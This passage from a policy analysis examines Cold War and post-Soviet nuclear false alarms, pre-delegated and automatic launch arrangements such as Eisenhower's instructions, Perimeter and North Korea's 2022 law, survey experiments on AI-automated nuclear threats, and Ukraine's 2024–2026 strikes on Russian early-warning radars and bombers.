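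On 6 June engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning appeared again. Bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the second alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference. Investigators blamed the chip, but in July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

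NORAD then gave its staff a display of outgoing messages and stopped using blank attack warnings to test the lines. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that AI could help operators recognise this kind of equipment fault.

### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. The computer reported that the United States had launched a Minuteman, a land-based nuclear missile, and then four more. Tensions were already high. A Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and Forden and colleagues note that the United States was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe.

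The apparent launches were sunlight reflected off high clouds. Soviet designers had put their warning satellites in long, looping orbits that gave them a shallow view of the American missile fields, so that a rocket's flame would stand out against dark space. Around the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor. RFE/RL reports that software should have filtered out the reflections but did not.

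Petrov decided within minutes that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, he later gave two main reasons. He expected an American first strike to involve a barrage of missiles, since five could not have crippled the Soviet Union, and he distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Ground radar detected nothing, but it could only have picked up missiles some minutes after the satellite alarm, so at first Petrov had little to go on except his own judgement. He described "a funny feeling in my gut" to the Washington Post. His superiors praised him but later reprimanded him over his paperwork.

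Petrov believed that nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported an attack, but Moscow might still not have launched. In *Entanglement*, the Russian contributors expect today's leaders to wait for radar confirmation. If Soviet leaders had done the same, they would have spent a frightening quarter of an hour waiting, and the radars would then have detected no missiles. It is hard to know what Petrov's superiors would have done, though, because the evidence comes mostly from his own recollections.

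### January 1995: a research rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. To them, the rocket looked something like an American Trident missile launched from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea. A single missile could have blinded Russian radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion ahead of a larger strike, though it could not have disarmed Russia by itself.

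This alarm went higher up the chain of command than the other three. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the Russian leader to his commanders, for the first time. Within minutes trackers could tell that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Svalbard about 24 minutes after launch.

Russian satellites had detected no launches from American missile fields, which was good evidence against a mass attack but much weaker evidence against a single missile. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that the Russian system could detect a massive attack but that Moscow could not rely on it to detect individual launches. Forden and colleagues warned in 2000 that both the radar and satellite networks were breaking down, and that this made accidental war more likely.

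The danger of the incident is hard to judge. Russia has not published an inquiry, and Yeltsin, who was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, may have wanted to make Russia's forces look alert. Even by his own account, he consulted his commanders and did not order a launch.

### An illustration: what a second sensor is worth

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows the value of checking one sensor against another and how much a state loses when it can no longer do so.

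Suppose a sensor catches 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 hours. These numbers are invented, but the false-alarm rate is not extravagant. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or communications fault might send out false information two or three times a year, which is once every 3,000 to 4,400 hours. If p is the chance, before any alarm, that an attack will begin in a given hour, then the chance that an alarm in that hour is real is:

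0.99p / (0.99p + 0.0001(1 − p))

Suppose that in peacetime the probability p of a real attack in any given hour is one in a million. In a million hours, or about 114 years, we would expect one real attack and 100 false alarms, so an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. Now suppose war breaks out and p rises to one in a thousand. In a thousand hours, or about six weeks, we would expect one real attack but only 0.1 false alarms, so the same alarm from the same sensor now has about a 91% chance of being real.

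A second, independent sensor of the same quality changes these figures a great deal:

| After the first sensor gives an alarm | Chance of a real attack, peacetime | Chance of a real attack, wartime |
|---|---|---|
| The second sensor also gives an alarm | 99% | over 99.9% |
| The second sensor is working and silent | 0.01% | 9% |
| An enemy has destroyed the second sensor | 1% | 91% |

If a second sensor detects nothing, the wartime chance of attack falls from 91% to about 9%, because a working sensor would miss only one real attack in a hundred. If an enemy has destroyed that sensor, the chance stays at 91%. Under the rule in the previous section, that is enough to justify launching if the leader has a lot to lose by waiting. Officers also have to know that the sensor is gone, because a destroyed sensor reports nothing too. If they think it is still working, they will put the chance of attack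 at 9% when it is really 91%.

The calculation assumes that the two sensors do not make the same mistake. That was a fair assumption in 1979 and 1980, when the faults were in NORAD's computers and the raw sensor data were sound. It would be a poor one if a hacker got into a network carrying data from both sensors.

Petrov used the number of missiles as a second check on the warning. An all-out American strike would almost never involve only five, so the small number was strong evidence of an error. But this reasoning doesn't work in a war where leaders already fear a limited nuclear attack, as Washington might in Acton's scenario, because five missiles would then look plausible.

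### Did the safeguards work, or was it luck?

Brown told Carter that the 1979 alarm was on the whole reassuring, since people had corrected the computer's error before anything dangerous happened. Hart and Goldwater likewise wrote of 1980 that the United States had "in no way" come close to nuclear war. They had a good case. The American alarms set off precautions, such as starting the bombers' engines, but an attack would have required many more steps and a presidential order.

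Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, is less reassured. He argues in *The Limits of Safety*, which the National Security Archive summarises, that the alarms exposed deeper flaws in the command system's design, and that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape. He also thinks the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis.

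The events of March 1980 suggest that rules can fail to prevent an error and that other precautions can still keep it harmless. Defense Secretary Harold Brown had told President Carter that new rules had eliminated any chance of test data entering the live warning system again. On 5 and 6 March it happened twice, once because an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). Nobody moved any forces. Before the second test, officers had given all the users 72 hours' notice and opened a telephone line between them, so they recognised the mistake immediately.

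On 15 March, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one of them at first appeared to be on a course that could reach the United States. This led to another threat assessment conference. If the chip had failed that day instead of in June, officers checking the sensors would have found real Soviet missiles in flight. They would probably still have recognized the false alarm, because the sensors would have shown four missiles rather than 200, but it would have taken longer.

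Four false alarms are too few to show how likely such an alarm is to cause a nuclear launch. Even if one serious false alarm in four led to a launch, there would be a 32% chance of getting through four in a row safely. How far each alarm went is more informative. By that measure the American record is fairly strong, because several separate checks exposed each error within minutes. The Soviet and Russian record is weaker, because in 1983 a great deal depended on one officer, and in 1995 the alarm reached the president.

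Political calm explains less of these outcomes than Sagan's argument might suggest. The 1980 alarms came about six months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and relations were even worse in 1983. But the two sides were not shooting at each other, and an officer who suspected a computer fault did not have to wonder whether the enemy had caused it. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers busy tracing false data could have coped with a real attack that followed it, but they did not have an answer.

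American safeguards also did nothing to control how Moscow might react to an American alert. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Moscow had some reason to worry, and complained of American "complacency" about false alerts. In 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and put their own on alert. A defence official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

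No one was attacking warning sensors during any of the four alarms, so the first step of the four-step chain was missing every time. The 1995 alarm came closest to the second step, since a missile meant to blind the radars would have opened a larger strike, but that attack was feared and never happened. No government launched on warning or delegated launch authority. The record is therefore good evidence that officers can catch a computer fault when their sensors are working, but only weak evidence about what they would do without those sensors.

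In June 1980 the Joint Chiefs told commanders not to move forces in response to computer-generated warnings unless the sensors directly confirmed the threat, according to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive. The rule would have kept the bomber crews in their barracks on 3 June. But if an enemy had destroyed the sensors, commanders would have had to break the rule or wait for a confirmation that could not come.

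## Delegated and automatic launch: Eisenhower's instructions, the Soviet Perimeter system and North Korea's 2022 law

Officers who cannot trust their sensors can still ask the president what to do, unless an attack has killed the president or cut communications with the forces. An enemy who expects such an attack to succeed may think it can avoid retaliation. To prepare for this, the United States secretly gave senior commanders launch authority in advance, the Soviet Union built a system to transfer that authority to officers in a bunker, and North Korea adopted a law providing for an automatic strike.

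### Eisenhower's instructions

In the mid-1950s, President Eisenhower first allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking American territory. He approved a broader authorisation in May 1957. Officials then spent more than two years turning it into detailed instructions, which he approved in late 1959 and which stayed secret for decades. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command among the officers who received authority.

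The instructions applied only to major attacks, including a submarine firing missiles at the United States, a nuclear attack on American territory, and a large assault on major American forces abroad. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor.

Documents the National Security Archive obtained in 1998 show further limits. After a Soviet attack, a commander had to "make every effort" to consult the president first, as long as he could do so without losing his command. If the Soviet Union had attacked the United States itself and nobody could reach the president, the head of Strategic Air Command was to order an attack on Soviet territory. If Soviet forces had attacked only American troops overseas, the commander there could use nuclear weapons against the attackers, but could not automatically strike the Soviet Union. The Atlantic commander also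 had to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*.

The instructions were much looser about which attacks abroad would justify a nuclear response. As Burr points out, they mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

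Eisenhower saw some of the dangers of delegation. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He did not want his senior commanders to delegate their authority further, for example to the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. He also had officials tighten the wording of the instructions so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to no one else. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was more worried about a leak. He thought that if allied governments found out, they might restrict the use of American nuclear weapons or even try to expel American forces.

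These were sensible precautions, but most of them depended on the commander knowing what had happened. An officer who could not reach Washington would have had trouble telling whether the president was dead or a cable had broken. He would also have had to judge this during a major attack, using communications that were also used for the conventional war.

### Kennedy's advisers and the change of 1968

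On 30 January 1961, ten days after Kennedy's inauguration, his national security adviser McGeorge Bundy sent him a memorandum on existing policies that needed review. In the memorandum, which appears in the Office of the Historian's *White House and Interdepartmental Coordination*, Bundy warned that a commander facing a substantial Soviet attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if a communications failure at either end of the line kept him from reaching the president. Kennedy nevertheless left Eisenhower's arrangement in place.

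President Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964, under the code name Furtherance. An aide's notes from his briefing, described in Burr (2012), *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, show that officials were not entirely clear about the chain of command. There was no vice president at the time, and according to the notes the power lay with the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. By law the Speaker of the House was next in line, so a commander told to consult the president's successor might have called the wrong person.

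The public did not know about Eisenhower's instructions. When Barry Goldwater, who later co-wrote the Senate report on false alarms, raised the subject in his 1964 presidential campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised Johnson to correct the record, but Johnson didn't.

The most dangerous of the standing instructions, in force until October 1968, called for a nearly automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whether or not either country was responsible. A single missile launched by mistake could in principle have led to the destruction of both countries.

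On 14 October Johnson's advisers asked him to change this. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, told him the old plan "was dangerous". The Joint Chiefs agreed to the change, and Johnson approved it the next day. The new instructions let commanders order a limited response against the country responsible for an attack, and required them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Burr notes that the records do not show why the change took so long or exactly what "limited" meant.

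It is also unclear how long pre-delegation lasted. Schwartz and Horowitz write in *Out of the Loop* (2025) that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said that some elements of pre-delegation still existed. As of 2012, the public record did not show whether any of it had survived or whether plans to protect the president's successors had replaced it.

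The American case is strong evidence for the third step of the four-step chain. A government that feared losing its leader delegated launch authority in peacetime, before anyone had attacked its command system. The case is weaker evidence for the fourth step. The president's advisers thought the instructions could cause a catastrophic mistake, but the declassified papers do not describe any commander coming close to using them.

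### How Perimeter is said to work

The Soviet Union had the same fear and used more machinery. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe a sequence with three conditions:

1. Someone has switched the system on.
2. Sensors that measure radiation, ground tremors and air pressure show that a nuclear weapon has exploded on Soviet territory.
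3. The system checks its communications link to the leadership and finds it dead.

Perimeter then transfers launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker. By most accounts, the crew there would fire special rockets that fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces. The nickname is misleading because the system automates the delegation of authority, but a person still has to decide whether to launch.

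There is good evidence that Perimeter existed, but the details come from only a few people. Schwartz and Horowitz draw on a 2009 Wired article, which relied heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter was still on duty. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it "may still be active in some form". No outsider has been able to check the conditions for launch, and Russia could have changed them since the 1980s.

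Yarynich thought the system made war less likely. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch on Perimeter and wait. If the warning was false, there would be no explosion and therefore no launch. If it was real, the bunker crew could retaliate even after the leader was dead, so he did not need to rush to launch. The argument is reasonable, and requiring an actual explosion is a real safeguard. Sunlight on clouds, which fooled Soviet satellites in 1983, would not have set off the ground sensors.

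The safeguard is weaker in a conventional war. An enemy might cut the link to the leadership by bombing a dual-use communications centre or hacking a network, without intending any nuclear attack. Perimeter would then need only one nuclear explosion on Russian soil, which could come from a limited strike or an accident with one of Russia's own weapons. The two events are very unlikely to happen together in peacetime, but the same fighting could cause both in a war. The officer in the bunker would have very little information to distinguish a limited strike from one that had destroyed the country.

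### North Korea's law

In September 2022, North Korea's parliament adopted a law on nuclear forces that gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the weapons. But if an enemy attack endangers the nuclear command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. The targets would include the source of the attack and the enemy's command.

Other clauses allow North Korea to strike first. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a paper in the Texas National Security Review, quotes the law's threat to use nuclear weapons if North Korea believes a "fatal military attack" on its key strategic sites is coming, or to take "the initiative in war". The law also covers non-nuclear attacks on the leadership and the nuclear command. That provision is probably aimed at South Korea, which has openly planned since 2016 to hit the North's leaders with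 conventional missiles if the North uses nuclear weapons.

"Automatically" in the law could mean that a computer would launch the missiles, or that officers have orders to fire once they lose contact with Kim. The threat might also be mostly a bluff, since a dictator has reasons not to let his generals launch nuclear weapons without him. The text of the law does not show which is true, and a published threat is poor evidence of how the missile units work.

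If the law describes a working plan, its condition for launch is worryingly vague. Perimeter reportedly requires both a nuclear explosion and a dead communications link, whereas the North Korean law requires only an attack that endangers the command system. The law does not specify how much danger is enough or who decides. An American cyberattack on a military network, or a conventional strike on a headquarters that also handles nuclear orders, might qualify.

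In September 2023, North Korea wrote its policy of developing nuclear weapons into its constitution. The amendment made the policy harder to give up in negotiations, but it did not define what an automatic strike would involve.

North Korea's law appeared fifteen months after Kroenig and Massa wrote that no nuclear state had a plan to use automated responses and pre-delegation to launch within minutes of a warning. They were discussing a narrow case, in which a state spots a dual-use aircraft and has to fire before the aircraft drops its bombs. Perimeter does not contradict them, because it acts only after an explosion. North Korea's law comes closer to contradicting them, since it calls for an immediate strike and could apply before any nuclear weapon has exploded. Whether it disproves their statement depends on whether North Korea has built anything to carry it out.

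Delegation is a bigger problem for another of Kroenig and Massa's arguments. They say that American bomber flights over the Korean peninsula would not lead Kim to launch, since launching would invite the attack he feared. They accept that he might launch if a full-scale invasion left him with nothing to lose. Both claims assume that Kim will be weighing the consequences at the time. If he has already ordered his officers to fire when the command system is in danger, the decision depends on how they understand that order, perhaps when they can't reach him.

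### Less haste, more hands on the weapons

Peter Feaver distinguishes between assertive control, in which political leaders keep tight control of the weapons, and delegative control, in which commanders have more freedom. A state with few weapons and little warning has a stronger reason to delegate, because a single strike might otherwise leave it unable to respond.

In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan argues that adding a backup to a complicated system can cause accidents as well as prevent failures, because the extra parts may interact in ways that nobody planned. A commander with delegated authority is a backup for the president, and a communications failure in peacetime can make him think the conditions for using that authority have been met. A rogue officer could also use the authority deliberately, though the declassified American papers show more concern about honest mistakes. *Cyber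 Operations and Nuclear Stability* adds that the fear of hacking alone could push states to delegate. A war game described in a later section helps to test this claim.

Under the decision rule from the earlier illustration, a leader who stands to lose the ability to retaliate might put the gain from launching at 50, and would then launch if he was at least 67% sure that the attack was real. If he trusts his commanders to retaliate after his death, the gain might fall to 5, and he would wait unless he was at least 95% sure. Delegation would therefore prevent a mistaken launch whenever a false alarm left him between 67% and 95% sure.

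Suppose there is a 2% chance of such an alarm during a war. Suppose also that each officer with delegated authority has a probability q of using it wrongly during the same war, independently of the others. With n officers, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

All of these numbers are invented, but they give an idea of how quickly the risk grows.

| Officers with authority | Risk if q is 1 in 1,000 | Risk if q is 1 in 100 |
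|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 18% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |

If q is 1 in 1,000, delegating to seven officers removes a 2% risk and adds a 0.7% risk, so it is worth doing. The two risks are about equal at 20 officers, and delegating to 100 would do much more harm than good, so Eisenhower was right to keep the group small.

But q is unlikely to stay constant during a war. An attack on shared communications could leave all seven commanders out of touch and short of information at once. If that raises q to 1 in 100, even seven officers add more risk than they remove. A president who judges the arrangement by how well his commanders behave in peacetime exercises will probably underestimate the risk.

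### Would an automatic threat be more believable?

Eisenhower's instructions and Perimeter were mainly meant to ensure retaliation, and both governments kept them secret. A government might also want to announce an automatic system to frighten an opponent. A threat to attack a country that can retaliate is often hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer would not take that into account unless someone had programmed it to. Schelling compared this kind of commitment to a driver in a game of chicken who throws his steering wheel out of the window, so that only the other driver can prevent a crash.

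Schwartz and Horowitz, two American political scientists, tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain. They asked people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

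In the first two experiments, members of the public each saw one version of the nuclear threat. In the third, members of parliament saw both versions in random order. The table shows the effect of making the threat automatic.

| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Perceived chance of a launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
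| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference | 9 points lower | No clear difference |

In the first experiment, 20% of those who read about the automatic system strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9% of those who read about human control. The description of the automatic system explicitly said that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the second experiment because a real system might have an override. Participants still found the automatic threat more believable than the human-controlled one, but it no longer clearly reduced their support for using force.

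The politicians' answers are harder to explain. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, so automation did not make the threat more credible to them. Yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Either could be true, but the experiment was designed to test a different theory and did not test these explanations.

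Most of the increase in the politicians' estimates came from making the nuclear threat explicit. *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the politicians put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after a vague warning, 38.5% after a nuclear threat under Putin's control and 39.1% after an automatic one. A leader who wanted to frighten them could get nearly all of that increase without giving up control of his weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that the incentive to automate is "somewhat limited". *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), their essay for a wider audience, is less careful. It says that automatic threats were more credible but doesn't separate the politicians' responses from the public's.

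The experiments also made the threat unusually easy to believe, because participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis, NATO governments would have to work out whether Putin had built such a system, whether it was active and whether he could still turn it off. To make such a threat, Russia would also have to contradict its own policy. In 2026 it told other governments that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

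Some American strategists want an automatic system for defence instead. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States may need its own Dead Hand, because stealthy and very fast missiles leave too little time for a president to respond. A system that waited for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter reportedly does, might reduce the pressure to decide quickly. The one in the Estonia scenario would increase that pressure, since it would launch on data from warning sensors alone. A radar fault like those officers caught within minutes during the Cold War would then be enough to start a nuclear war, unless someone could still stop the launch.

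## Ukraine's strikes on Russian warning radars and bombers

Nobody had attacked the sensors in the false alarms of 1979 to 1995. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones hit a Russian site at Armavir, near the Black Sea, that has two large radars for detecting nuclear missiles. A year later Ukraine struck Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and it was still hitting them in 2026. Russian doctrine allows the use of nuclear weapons in response to some attacks of this kind, but Russia did not use them.

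### Armavir and Orsk

The drones reached Armavir on 22 or 23 May. Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the two radars. Ground photographs seem to show severe damage to both buildings, according to The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (2024). Radar antennas are fragile, so even modest damage can disable one for a long time.

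Nobody outside Russia seems to know how long the two radars were out of service. *Early warning*, an online inventory of Russian sensors, lists both as operational in 2026, but as of August 2026 there was no firm public evidence that they were working again.

On 26 May drones targeted another radar, at Orsk, near the border with Kazakhstan and about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Satellite images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar.

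An unnamed Ukrainian intelligence source told Reuters that both sites monitored Ukrainian forces in southern Ukraine. But an American official told the Washington Post that neither site had supported Russia's war, and the United States expressed its concern to Ukraine.

### What Armavir could see

In *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, James Acton (2024) thinks Ukraine may have had a conventional military reason for hitting Armavir. The radars there faced south, away from most of Ukraine, but covered Kherson, Crimea and the approaches to Crimea. They could probably detect some of the ATACMS, short-range ballistic missiles that the United States had supplied that spring. Ukraine fired more of these missiles at Crimea about a week after the strike, and may have wanted to blind the radars first.

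Responsible Statecraft's *Droning Russia's nuke radars is the dumbest thing Ukraine can do* argues instead that the radars could not reliably detect ATACMS, because the missiles climb no higher than about 40 kilometres.

Whether the radar at Armavir could see an ATACMS over Sevastopol, the main naval base in Crimea, depends on the angle of the radar's lowest beam. A radar beam travels in nearly a straight line while the Earth curves away beneath it, so at a distance d the radar cannot see anything lower than roughly d²/2R, where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. Sevastopol is about 600 kilometres from Armavir, which gives a minimum height of about 28 kilometres if the lowest beam points at the horizon. An ATACMS near the top of its flight would then just be visible. If the lowest beam points two degrees above the horizon, the minimum rises to about 49 kilometres and the missile stays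 out of sight. (The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly, which lowers both figures by about 7 kilometres.) The actual angle is uncertain, and Ukrainian planners may not have known it either.

Even on Acton's reading, Ukraine had little to gain, because its missiles were already getting through to Crimea while the radars were working. The attack on Orsk is harder to explain, because that radar points over Kazakhstan towards the Middle East and western China and could not have monitored southern Ukraine. Perhaps the planners misunderstood the radar's purpose, or wanted to show that they could reach any site in Russia.

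In Acton's original scenario, the attacker has a good conventional motive that the victim fails to see. Ukraine had no such motive for striking the radar at Orsk. An officer in Moscow wondering who would gain from a blind spot facing the Indian Ocean might well have thought of American submarines before Ukraine.

### How much warning Russia kept

Acton judged that the strikes probably did little harm to Russia's warning system as a whole, because it has some redundancy. *Early warning* lists working radars at eleven sites, including Armavir and Orsk, and two more radars near Moscow that can help. Most of them face other directions, though, so the loss mattered mainly for detecting missiles from the south.

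Responsible Statecraft describes an example in which an American submarine in the Indian Ocean fires a Trident missile at Moscow on a fairly low path, with a flight time of 18 to 19 minutes. The radar at Armavir would detect the missile about six minutes after launch, whereas the radars at Moscow would not detect it until eight or nine minutes after launch. Officers would then need another minute or two to confirm the track, leaving Russia's leaders six or seven minutes at most to decide. Losing Armavir would therefore shorten their decision time by two or three minutes, a large share of what they had.

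Satellites could make up for some of this, but Russia has few. It has launched six of its current Tundra satellites since 2015, and a full set would be ten. Four were working in January 2024, shortly before the attacks. *Early warning* says four are enough, in principle, to watch all the likely launch areas continuously, but not enough to detect launches reliably. Responsible Statecraft argues that the satellites watch only the American missile fields, with gaps even there, and cannot see launches from submarines elsewhere.

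At the end of 2025, orbital data suggested that only one of the four satellites might still be working, because the others had stopped making their usual corrections. Trackers then noticed that all four had begun drifting west at about the same time, which looked more like a planned move than a series of failures. Their radio signals also seemed normal. By January 2026 it was again possible that all four were working. Russia relies on satellites less than the United States does, so it would still have some warning of an attack without them. But while Armavir was down, officers had fewer ways to check an alarm from the south.

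### Spiderweb and after

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* reports that Ukrainian agents had smuggled the drones into Russia. The drones hit aircraft at bases as far away as eastern Siberia. A truck heading for a fifth base, Ukrainka in the Far East, caught fire before it arrived.

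The main targets were dual-use weapons rather than sensors. The Tu-95 bomber is part of Russia's nuclear force, but Russia had used it for three years to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine. Ukraine therefore had a much better conventional reason to attack the bombers than the radars.

Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, finds that imagery and foreign officials support a loss of about twelve. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* cites a higher count by analysts at Janes, a defence publisher, who included heavily damaged aircraft. Some of the gap arises because not every aircraft that was hit was destroyed. Ukrainian sources later reported 41 hit and "at least 13" destroyed.

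Ukrainian drones attacked Russian bombers again in the summer of 2026 at Engels, a major base about 800 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. *Ukraine Knocks Out Two of Russia's Irreplaceable Tu-95 Strategic Bombers*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, relays the Telegraph's account of satellite images showing two wrecked aircraft. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine struck Tu-95 at base Russia launches its cruise missiles* gives more detail on the second aircraft. In late November Ukraine said it had struck Savasleyka, a base for MiG-31 jets that fire Kinzhal missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads. Cole's *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets* notes that Moscow did not comment.

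| Attack | Ukraine's claim | What imagery or outside analysts support |
|---|---|---|
| Armavir, May 2024 | No public claim at first | Damage to at least one of two radars |
| Orsk, May 2024 | No public claim at first | Fire near the site, no visible damage to the radar |
| Spiderweb, June 2025 | 41 aircraft hit | Liang: seven Tu-95s, four medium-range Tu-22M3 bombers and one transport; Janes: at least 22 aircraft destroyed or heavily damaged |
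| Engels, mid-July 2026 | One Tu-95 destroyed | Tail torn off |
| Engels, 28 August 2026 | One Tu-95 hit, plus fuel and ammunition depots | About a third of the right wing gone |
| Savasleyka, late November 2026 | Three MiG-31s and two Su-34s hit | Not confirmed |

Estimates of how many bombers Russia has left are also uncertain. A Ukrainian analyst quoted by Euromaidan Press thought in August 2026 that Russia had at most 12 Tu-95s able to fly. But *Rusija neteko pusės strateginių bombonešių Tu-95MS*, from the Lithuanian news site 15min, reports that Russian crews used 24 in October, out of 55 before the war. The losses are serious because Russia stopped building the Tu-95 in 1992, but Kyiv's supporters have tended to exaggerate them.

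### What the doctrine allowed

When the drones hit Armavir, Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine was in force. It allowed nuclear use in response to an attack on sites that Russia needed for nuclear retaliation, and an early-warning radar is an obvious example. It allowed nuclear use in response to other conventional attacks only if they threatened "the very existence of the state", according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*.

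Vladimir Putin approved a new version in November 2024, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) gives the official English text. The condition about attacks that would disrupt a nuclear response is almost unchanged. The main changes are elsewhere:

- A conventional attack now needs only to create a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus.
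- Russia may use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that a massive wave of aircraft, missiles or drones has taken off and crossed its border.
- An attack by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear one counts as a joint attack by both, which seems to describe Ukraine and the United States.

The new text also allows nuclear use once Russia has "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, which in effect permits launch on warning. Radars such as Armavir supply much of that data. An attack on them could therefore meet one condition for nuclear use and make it harder for Russia to tell whether another had been met.

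These conditions make nuclear use possible but do not commit Russia to any response. The president decides, and the document lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use as one of its principles.

CSIS thought Spiderweb met the conditions. In Meduza's *Untangling Operation 'Spiderweb'* (2025), Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, argued that it did not, because bombers play "at best a supporting role" in retaliation. Podvig has the better case. CSIS itself counts only 586 of Russia's roughly 2,832 strategic warheads as assigned to aircraft. If Ukraine had destroyed every bomber, Russia could still have retaliated with the roughly four-fifths of its warheads on land-based missiles and submarines. The Armavir strike comes closer to meeting the conditions, because warning radars would let Russia launch its silo missiles before an attack destroyed them.

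### What Russia did

Moscow said very little about Armavir at first. Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, was the first official figure to acknowledge the attack. On 25 May he speculated that the United States might have known of it or even directed it. On 3 June Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, warned of an "asymmetrical response" and accused Washington of failing to restrain Ukraine. Russian forces were already holding exercises with tactical nuclear weapons when the attack took place. Moscow had announced the exercises earlier in May in response to statements by Western officials.

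Russia's response to Spiderweb was also muted. Ryabkov urged Washington and London to prevent further escalation, and Putin told President Trump that Russia would respond. In the days after the attack, CSIS found no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture.

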